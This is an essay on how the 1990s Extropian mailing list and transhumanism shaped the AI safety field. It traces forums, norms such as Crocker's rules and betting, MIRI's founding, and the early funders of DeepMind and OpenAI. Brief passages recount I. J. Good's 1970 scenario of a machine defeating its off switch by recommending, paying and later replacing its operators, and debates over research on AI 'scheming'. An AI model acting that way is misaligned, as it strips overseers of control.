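# How 1990s transhumanism shaped the AI safety field

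## The Extropians, the singularitarians and the field that came after them

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind and body. The Extropians, its libertarian wing in the 1990s, were a mostly American circle that grew from a few hundred people to some thousands and met through a magazine and a mailing list. They argued about freezing the dead for later revival, settling space, copying minds into computers and building machines more intelligent than any human. Some of them later founded or inspired the first organisations concerned with the danger from such machines. Part of today's AI safety field, the people and organisations working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, grew from those beginnings. Historians, critics and members of the field disagree about how large a part.

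*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself. The modern sense comes from Max More, the Extropians' founder, who in 1990 defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". More used "posthuman" to mean a person whose physical and mental capacities far exceed any human's.

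### A magazine, a mailing list and five principles

More, born Max O'Connor, was a British philosophy student who had helped start cryonics (the freezing of the dead) in England before he moved to the University of Southern California. There he and another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The mailing list followed in 1991. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) and Bostrom both date the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that ran the conferences, to 1992, but *The Subculture*, another account of the circle, gives 1990.

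The first conference, Extro 1, took place in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his keynote that robots would inevitably supersede humans. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), also spoke. Four more conferences had followed by 2001. The Extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than the conferences. According to Hughes, most Extropians never met another one in person. Bostrom recalls that the quality of the list's postings was "varied (putting it mildly)", but that many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-nineties.

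More wrote the creed, the Extropian Principles, and kept revising it. The wording shifted (a text from August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, has "personal power" where later versions have "effectiveness"), but in the early 1990s the list settled at five. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, explained at length what he wanted from each:

- Boundless Expansion meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. In practice Extropians treated shortages of resources as temporary and dismissed environmentalists who predicted collapse.
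- Self-Transformation meant smart drugs, meditation, learning techniques and an interest in cryonics, with no regulator to judge the risks on a person's behalf. Some members took new names. When The Observer (1995) profiled the movement, it listed a Mark Plus and a Simon! D Levy.
- Dynamic Optimism meant answering gloomy forecasts with work on the problem, and not waiting for God or the state to solve it.
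- Intelligent Technology meant speeding up research in fields such as AI, genetics and nanotechnology, and expecting to merge with the results.
- Spontaneous Order meant markets and voluntary arrangements in place of government. More's remedy for pollution, he told the Ottawa Citizen (1995), was to privatise the air.

An Extropian could worry about dangerous machines without breaking any of the five Principles, but little in them encouraged this. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence refused to hold progress back. Hughes reports that list members sometimes discussed technological catastrophe but generally dismissed it as easy to remedy or a risk worth taking. He had recently become an officer of a rival organisation, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat, but it fits the text of the Principles well enough. Moravec,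 who sat on the Institute's board, went further than that. When asked about the social consequences of robots taking over, he replied that they hardly mattered, because humans would drop away like a spent rocket stage.

More later softened the politics. The list's archive dates this revision to 1998, not 2000, the date Hughes gives and others have repeated. More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked subscribers on 4 September 1998 to comment on a draft with seven principles, and on 21 October he announced a nearly final text in which Open Society replaced Spontaneous Order. In 1996 he had included democracy, along with feudalism and authoritarianism, among the things humanity was evolving away from. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, he endorsed the rule of law and accepted many kinds of open society, including ones with bureaucratic institutions. He still rejected coercive control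 by "self-proclaimed experts". The list's members changed their politics less than he did, and a 2002 poll still found a libertarian majority among them.

### From believing in a singularity to working for one

A singularity here means a predicted break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical change. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a 1993 essay, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge connected the singularity to Good's mechanism and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

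People used the term "singularity" loosely from the start. Some meant Vinge's event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and others meant fast change of any kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught programmer, had kept to the first meaning in *The Plan to Singularity*, and he later complained on the Extropians list that the second was crowding it out (Yudkowsky, 2001).

For most Extropians, belief in the singularity was optional. In his 1996 text, More attributed the expectation of a singularity to "some of us", in a single sentence under Dynamic Optimism. When he rewrote that passage in 1998, he kept the sentence about accelerating progress but removed its mention of the singularity. People who considered the singularity central needed another name, and Mark Plus had already coined "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept. In a remark preserved in an Alignment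 Forum entry, Yudkowsky recalled that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and redefined it to require activism.

Yudkowsky set up a separate mailing list in April 1999, at nineteen. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the parent of the new one and repeated three complaints about the older list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, too many low-quality posts, and no members with the resources to do anything. He therefore vetted every member of the new list, banned general philosophy and ethics, and sent people back to the Extropians list if they wanted to debate whether a given future was desirable. He wrote that brains were in oversupply relative to money, so he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

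Besides action, the Extropians and the singularitarians differed on whom the singularity was for. Extropian ethics began with the individual who improves himself, and Hughes read Extropianism as a plan to survive what was coming by staying at the front of the technological race. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) excluded from the singularitarian movement anyone who wanted a private singularity. A singularitarian could be selfish, or even think that the new intelligence would wipe out humanity, but had to be willing to share everyone else's fate.

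The singularitarians were still not a safety movement, and they wanted the singularity "as fast as possible", in the words of the list's charter. Yudkowsky, who founded the field's first research organisation, was initially in a hurry to build superintelligence. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, planet-wide war, and hoped that a superintelligence would arrive first, since an intelligence, unlike a weapon, could have a conscience. He also thought that each day of delay would mean about 150,000 more deaths, his count of daily deaths from all causes. Despite his fears about nanotechnology, he opposed any ban on it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would make laws against AI more likely. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, notes that Yudkowsky has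 since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Europeans in the movement were less drawn to anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association to make room for other political views. Bostrom dates the founding to early 1998. Hughes says 1997, but Bostrom, as a founder, is probably more reliable. They also wanted academic respectability and distance from the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier transhumanist gatherings.

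Its founding documents were a list of frequently asked questions and the Transhumanist Declaration, which has seven articles. The fifth warns that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology to needless prohibition, and also tragic if a war or disaster brought about with advanced technology left no intelligent life. The second warning is closer than anything in More's Principles to the later idea of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The sixth article calls for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and the seventh advocates the well-being of all sentient beings and supports no political party. The list of questions also says, in a passage that would have been out of place in *Extropy*, that if only the rich can afford to make themselves more intelligent, a society that objects should tax and redistribute.

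Hughes presents all this as a break, and More's milder Principles as the Extropians' later response to it. The claim of a break is better supported than the claim about the Principles, since More was already circulating his revision in 1998, while Bostrom and several dozen collaborators were still drafting the Declaration. More also contributed to their documents, and his Institute eventually affiliated with the Association after a tense start. The two groups did not split over whether to restrict technology. In the Declaration's third article, the drafters preferred an open embrace of new technology to any attempt to "ban or prohibit it", a position that More and Yudkowsky could both have endorsed.

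### The Singularity Institute and the field of 2026

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's first stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where Friendly meant good for humanity. It therefore began as a project to build such an AI. When the tax authorities recognised it as a charity the following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the news on the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* and asked for donations.

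Four other regulars of the 1990s influenced what came next. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student who had started the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph, joined him there. Robin Hanson, an economist, opened the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, where Yudkowsky did much of his best-known writing. Max More stayed with life extension and later headed the cryonics organisation Alcor.

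In 2026, people work on AI safety in the safety teams of the companies that build AI, in universities, in charities and in government institutes, and they can make a career of it without meeting a transhumanist. Technical researchers work on alignment, that is, making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers or humanity intend. They train models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities and deception, and try to work out what happens inside them. Others draft laws and safety standards, inspect the companies from outside, or campaign for a halt to development. Much of the work is now experimental, because the systems exist and large numbers of people use them. Earlier, the field mostly reasoned from theory about machines that nobody had built. Burden dates the change to the years after 2014.

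### What counts as inherited

A similarity between the Extropians and the AI safety field is weak evidence of influence, because engineers who think hard about the same machines will reach many of the same conclusions independently. A trait of the field therefore counts as inherited from the Extropians only if it came through people or texts common to both and no other source explains it equally well.

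The word "singularitarian" came from the transhumanists. Mark Plus coined it, Yudkowsky adopted it, and nobody has proposed another origin. The worry about intelligent machines did not start with them, which may surprise readers who know the field through its Extropian founders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom carried that worry into the field, but others had voiced it decades earlier. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, collected earlier warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (published under his user name, lukeprog, 2012), including Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion of machine intelligence could end in utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A year later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician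 who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

In 1965 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history of transhumanism quotes the passage but stops just before that proviso. In 1970 Good explained that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also called for an association to study the matter. Both the case for worrying and the proposal to organise around it were therefore in print before More left school.

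The second condition will weaken claims of Extropian influence the most, because the Extropians borrowed so much from others. Hostility to regulators is one example. Yudkowsky explained its origins by saying that singularitarianism grew out of transhumanist anarcho-capitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction, which grew out of science and engineering. A programmer in the 1990s could have picked up the attitude from any of these.

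The evidence is also incomplete, because the public archive of the list goes back only to 1996. Subscribers to the early list agreed to keep it private, and lukeprog judged it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to publish. For the five years before 1996, when many of the arguments may have first been made, historians have the magazine, some press reports and participants' memories.

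## From the Extropians list to LessWrong: rules of discussion

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable copy that went online in March 2026, opened with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, even though the list's first five years are missing. Its maker then added the successor list, to which many of the same people had moved, bringing the total to 256,000 messages. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, described being "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk the members had covered in 1996. This impression should be discounted somewhat, because a reader who knows what came later will notice the messages that fit and skim the others. Similar topics are also weak evidence of influence. A way of arguing is easier to trace, because a few people carried it from one forum to the next.

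### The forums in order

Yudkowsky's vetted singularitarian list of 1999 was a first attempt to get away from the Extropians' general conversation. SL4 came next, and *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much futurism a person can hear without alarm. The list was moderated, and subscribers discussed transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said advanced topics usually took priority over going over the basics again.

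The Extropians and SL4 had not quarrelled, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first online chat. People brought their old arguments to the new list. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen, a longtime Extropian, mentioned on SL4 that he had lost his first paper on the singularity. The writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy of the paper, *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), and posted it the same day.

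According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, the move from mailing lists to blogs grew out of Yudkowsky's failure to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. He mostly stopped posting on SL4 to do AI safety research himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach the reasoning skills the research needed until there was a culture that could keep producing researchers. This is the community's own account, but if it is right, the rationalist community began partly as a way to recruit AI safety researchers.

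Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson became the main writers of the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom 2019) describes the blog's theme as bringing one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. With this change of subject, many people joined the conversation who didn't care about cryonics or nanotechnology.

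In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog on software modelled on Reddit, where readers vote posts up and down. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* mentions that some of the first users came from SL4. Wei Dai was one of those who posted on the Extropians list, SL4 and LessWrong in turn, and he now hosts an index of the Extropians' messages. LessWrong was nearly inactive in 2015 and 2016, and a new team took it over in 2017.

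That team then opened the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for technical work on AI. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, newcomers must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient. None of these forums ever required a degree, but the reputation needed to join the Alignment Forum is also a kind of credential.

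### A thread from September 1996

The 1996 thread *Darwinian Extropy* gives a fair idea of how members argued about superintelligence. Early on, they discussed whether superintelligent beings would strip the solar system of its resources and, if so, why nobody could see this happening around other stars. One subscriber assumed that people would design the first such beings to be benign. Clemmensen thought a superintelligence was more likely to arise spontaneously. Even if someone designed it, he added, the original design would have little influence on what it became, because it would control its own development. The Singularity Institute took on much the same problem four years later. In the thread, it took up only a paragraph, next to a suggestion that a superintelligence might turn itself into a neutron star to shorten its signalling delays.

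Anders Sandberg then objected to the scenario he called archetypal, in which a workstation at MIT transcends overnight and takes over the world. He expected a succession of better and better minds, with people learning from each one about the dangers of the next, and a world with many intelligences of different sizes. Clemmensen granted that this was plausible but thought his own scenario was more likely. He expected the first superintelligence to be an experimenter, a workstation and a body of software working together, rather than an AI working alone. He thought it would improve itself quickly because its makers had wanted a superintelligence.

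Hanson, then at Caltech, objected to the word "plausible". He argued that Clemmensen had only described something logically possible, as any description without a contradiction does. People, companies and nations can all change themselves rapidly, Hanson wrote, but *useful* rapid change is much harder, and Clemmensen had given no reason why it should be easier here.

Clemmensen gave one ten days later. He argued that a superintelligence with a large computer component could understand and reprogram itself, which no person or company can do. Hanson asked why it would understand itself better than humans understand themselves. Clemmensen answered that nobody knows the basics of human thought but engineers do know the basics of computing, so a partly computerised mind could build better hardware and software for itself in "a rapid feedback process".

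Hanson compared this with the world economy. Economists understand its basics and can improve it, yet it does not explode, because good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. Clemmensen rejected the comparison, pointing out that computing power had doubled every eighteen months for thirty years. He added that companies that used their current computers to design the next ones were already primitive versions of what he had in mind.

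In his last reply, the best message in the exchange, Hanson accepted that the doubling would go on but asked what it depended on. He argued that if more researchers would greatly speed it up, companies would be hiring more of them, and if cleverer researchers would, companies would be paying far more for cleverness. Companies were doing neither, so he concluded that ideas were plentiful and that the expensive part was the "grunge work" of trying them out, which is funded according to the size of the market. He therefore expected artificial minds to bring faster growth but no sudden jump.

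Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, objected that no precedent could apply because there had never been a feedback loop of this kind. Hanson replied that there had been one, since research improves education, which improves research. Leitl conceded the point ("You are right, of course") but narrowed his objection. He argued that individual researchers' intelligence had stayed nearly constant throughout that history, and that this time it would rise too, within weeks or months.

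The standard of argument in this exchange was higher than the list's reputation suggests. Hanson made Clemmensen explain how the possibility he raised would come about, and then give evidence for that explanation. Each man quoted the other before replying. Yet in seven messages, neither gave a probability for his view or said what observation would change his mind. Neither offered a bet, although Hanson was the list's chief advocate of betting.

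A later dispute on LessWrong repeated arguments from the 1996 thread, but it also produced a test of the opposing views, which the thread never did. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued over how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano reasoned from the smooth growth of economies and technologies, much as Hanson had. Yudkowsky objected, much as Clemmensen and Leitl had, that anyone can find some curve that looks smooth afterwards. They also looked for a question on which their views gave different odds, and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, but one result at those odds is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

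Some of the original participants still debate each other. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate on AI futures in January 2026 among More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More.

### Crocker's rules

Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer on the Extropians list, used to complain that some people took offense so easily that they brought communication to a halt. Other subscribers named a rule after him, and *Crocker's Rules* (Yudkowsky, 1999) put it in the form still used today. People who declare Crocker's rules let others say anything to them, on the understanding that "if I take offense, it's my fault". In return, they get information faster, including unpleasant information. The message dates from September 1999, about four months before the SL4 mailing list existed, so the practice came from the Extropians.

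Hal Finney, a cryptographer, objected that almost nobody outside the list lived by such rules, so people who did would keep giving offence and then lose time repairing it, and some would hide their hurt and grow resentful. He preferred a maxim from computer protocol design: "be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept." Yudkowsky replied that Finney had just restated the rule, which applied only to what a person hears and did not permit anyone to be rude. He agreed that people should not adopt it under peer pressure.

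But Crocker had also hoped, in the first message, that the discipline would spread and "drive out the sick culture" of manners. The next day Yudkowsky wrote that the main point was to stop people from objecting to posts because they were offended, a rule that would apply to everyone on a list, including those who had not declared Crocker's rules. Another subscriber had pointed out that if everyone ought to follow the rules, any offence is always the fault of the person who takes it. Crocker was content to go that far. He wrote that Extropians questioned ageing, death and God, and asked why they should not question politeness too.

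LessWrong's written definition adopts the more modest version of the rules, treating them as a discipline rather than a privilege. Declaring them gives nobody permission to insult others. A forum that admires people who never take offence may still put pressure on those who do, and women were among those who left the Extropians list over its style of argument.

### Bets, Popper and Bayes

Hanson proposed "idea futures" as a way to settle disputed questions through a market. Traders buy and sell a coupon that pays a dollar if a claim turns out to be true. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price, whatever their credentials. The Observer thought the scheme remarkable enough in 1995 to put Hanson first among the Extropian thinkers.

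Members also made dated forecasts without a market. In 1995, Eric Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians gave their best estimates of when indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids would arrive, and Tabarrok later looked back at their forecasts. Economists had the betting idea too, and the University of Iowa had run a small election market since 1988. But the AI safety field more likely got the idea from the Extropians list, because Hanson was closely involved with the field's community from the list through Overcoming Bias.

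People on the list mostly gave explicit probabilities when they had a reason to calculate them. In August 1996 Hanson was drafting an essay on the "Great Filter", his name for whatever prevents nearly all lifeless matter from ever becoming a civilisation visible across space. Bostrom replied with a formula for the chance that humans should already have detected other technological life. It multiplied the probability that such life evolves by, among other things, a number that depended on how far astronomers had searched. If that number were large and they had still found nothing, technological life must be rare. That would be reassuring, because it would explain why astronomers had found no other civilisations without assuming a disaster. Bostrom doubted that the number was large enough, and asked whether anybody knew the facts.

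In September, Hanson argued that if the filter still lay ahead, humanity had one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of ever spreading through space, and Extropians should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters. His warning was unusual on the list, whose members generally dismissed catastrophe.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1996) also shows how public argument among strangers could change an essay. A week after posting a draft, Hanson apologised to the Extropians list for rewriting it so often that ten readers would have seen ten different essays. When a subscriber argued that useful hands had evolved before large brains, Hanson changed his list of evolutionary steps, more quickly than any journal would have allowed. Extropians shared this way of arguing with other internet users. Programmers had argued at length with strangers on Usenet, an older system of internet discussion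 groups, since the 1980s, and people usually answered e-mail by quoting an opponent paragraph by paragraph.

More's philosophy of criticism had less lasting influence. He drew on Karl Popper, who held that nobody can prove a theory true and that knowledge grows when people open their guesses to criticism. From 1998 More's principles included one called Rational Thinking, which he applied to the principles themselves. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) numbered the text version 3.11, like software, and called it "an evolving framework". LessWrong's writers kept this openness to criticism but mostly replaced Popper's philosophy with Bayesian reasoning.

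That replacement came from the universities. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 1 to 9 (10 per cent) and sees evidence four times likelier if the claim is true should move to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Statisticians had built a school of thought on this long before 1991. Since the 1970s psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had measured how badly people update their beliefs unaided, and they produced much of the catalogue of biases that gave Overcoming Bias its name. The Extropians contributed the norms of discussion and the interest in betting, and writers from their circle later turned the academic work into a popular course.

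### Outside review

Hanson tried to get outsiders to examine the Extropians' central idea. In 1998, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited more than thirty people to comment, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. Many of the others were regulars on the list. Hanson left readers to judge how well the exercise had worked.

Academic computer scientists mostly stayed away for years afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the people worried about existential risk "very fringe". The best argument for the forums is that probably no journal would have published Clemmensen and Hanson in 1996, and researchers who waited for one to do so would have started about twenty years later.

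What grew up in the meantime is the subject of *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors. They describe the field as an epistemic culture, meaning a group with its own values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and they date it from the early 2000s. Their ethnography examines four practices that hold the group together:

- web forums and career advice
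- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Forums, forecasting, career advice and prize money reinforce one another in AI safety. Ahmed and co-authors imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the forums, chooses a career on their advice and joins a company that builds language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. People with this background work in industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and co-authors find that their influence has survived both public criticism and the loss of a large donor. The forums and forecasting have clear forerunners on the Extropians list, but the career advisers and prize money do not.

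By design, the account does not examine neighbouring groups in depth, such as researchers working on AI's present harms. It therefore explains how the AI safety community reproduces itself, but does not show whether that community is more closed than other young fields.

Transformer makes the stronger charge that a small, homogeneous community is driving much of society's preparation for advanced AI and that its ideas get too little scrutiny. Funders, researchers and company staff share offices and houses, and sometimes have sexual relationships with one another. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world avoid the established conferences and reinvent existing methods. The article also quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming" (AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims) with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists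 saw what they hoped to see. Those researchers take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much AI safety work, so not all the criticism comes from outsiders.

Defenders mostly answer that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, defended hiring people he already knew by saying that strangers take time to vet. Peer review in computer science is also working badly, with so many overworked referees having chatbots do their reviews that a major conference has publicly condemned the practice. In 2023 Krueger, who wants more contact with academia, collected less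 flattering reasons from researchers who did not publish in the usual places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

The argument about speed is strong against journals but weaker against checking itself, which is the focus of Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, but a safety researcher has to show what it will not do in the worst case, perhaps while it is hiding something. Navaie argues that this calls for stricter evidence. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and an account of what remains uncertain, with graded levels of disclosure for findings that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

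Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and he gives the field credit for this. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though all three can be done without a journal. The sample is tiny, so the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie did all the coding himself. He is now coding at least thirty papers with a second reader. He has no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the forums and how much the field shares with the rest of computer science.

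## The Singularity Summit, DeepMind and the early donors

Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the start of the Singularity Institute. They first discussed the idea with Yudkowsky in May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded. Foresight also helped publicise the Singularity Institute. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the new institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI.

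For its first few years the institute did little besides support Yudkowsky's research. Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, recruited Bostrom and Foresight's Christine Peterson as advisers. According to Timelines, the institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to people with technology fortunes.

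### Thiel and the Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had posted in the same online discussions as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other donors' gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and they gave enough to reach that limit. He joined its board of advisers six days before the fundraiser closed.

Thiel, and later his foundation, kept giving until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. That averages about $160,000 a year over ten years, which was a lot for the institute even though it was very little for Thiel. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute, more than Thiel's first gift.

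Thiel also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and the San Francisco Chronicle called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The institute held one every year until 2012, mostly in the Bay Area but in New York in 2009 and 2011. The Summits attracted technologists and entrepreneurs from outside the old mailing lists and gave the institute much of its access to rich and well-connected people. After the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, EA Global took on some of its character. EA Global is the conference of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Amy Willey Labenz, executive producer of the last three Summits, organised EA Global in some years.

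Thiel has since turned against the cause. New Statesman (2025) quotes his remark that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with another of his remarks, that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist, "as an effective altruist". He may have agreed with the institute in 2006 and changed his mind later, or he may always have cared more about the technology than about the danger. His investment in DeepMind suggests the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

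### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had known singularitarians for years. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who took part in the early list discussions and became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. Legg had also argued with Yudkowsky by e-mail about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning machine. Yudkowsky claimed that a cut-down version of AIXI would fail a fair test that ordinary reasoning could pass, and Legg tried to guess the test.

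On Halloween 2009, Legg spoke about machine superintelligence to some fifty people at UKH+, a British transhumanist group. Wood (2009) described the last of Legg's 43 slides in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers could do a thousand trillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like machines. The most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, and an almost human-level program running on one might suddenly become superintelligent. Legg expected no practical theory of Friendly AI to exist by then.

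"Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's term, so Legg's fear, or at least the way he framed it, probably came from Yudkowsky's circle. His technical ideas came mainly from university research on learning machines and the brain. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do practically any mental task a human can) and its risks with people partly to "see how they react to it", because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

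In 2010 Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis were looking for money to build such a machine. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Accounts differ about where Hassabis and Thiel first spoke. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, places their meeting at the Singularity Summit. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction, but describes a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house. Both accounts could be true if Yudkowsky introduced them at the Summit and they talked at length at the party.

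Hassabis had been preparing for the meeting for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess. According to Business Insider, he told Thiel that the best players understand the distinct strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces are worth the same. The remark persuaded Thiel to see all three founders the next day. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors. This was more than the total that MIRI credits to Thiel's foundation.

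Yudkowsky's part in this is easy to exaggerate. Hassabis had picked out Thiel long before the party, and a determined founder with a year to prepare might have reached him another way. But very few investors in 2010 would listen to a pitch for AGI, so it mattered to know one who would.

Safety doesn't seem to have been Thiel's main reason for investing. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same Mallaby book, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped putting money in because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. (The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to think of AGI in 2012, and it is hard to disagree.)

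### Musk, OpenAI and Altman's remark

About two years after the party, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Over lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that. According to Metz and colleagues, he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

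DeepMind needed far more money than its early backers would supply, and Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more but would not accept their conditions, which were a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. The board first met in August 2015, at SpaceX. By then Musk had fallen out with Google's Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk had also lost any say over DeepMind when Google bought it, and later in 2015 he and Sam Altman founded OpenAI.

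In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase that The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats. Altman was probably partly teasing, since Yudkowsky by then wanted AGI development stopped.

Altman combined two different kinds of influence, Yudkowsky's personal introduction and the effect of his writing on people's ideas. The introduction brought DeepMind money, but Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and Legg already feared it. Altman's larger claim was that Yudkowsky's writing made people want to work on AGI. If that is right, Yudkowsky affected the companies more through his readers than through his contacts, and the effect was the opposite of what he wanted.

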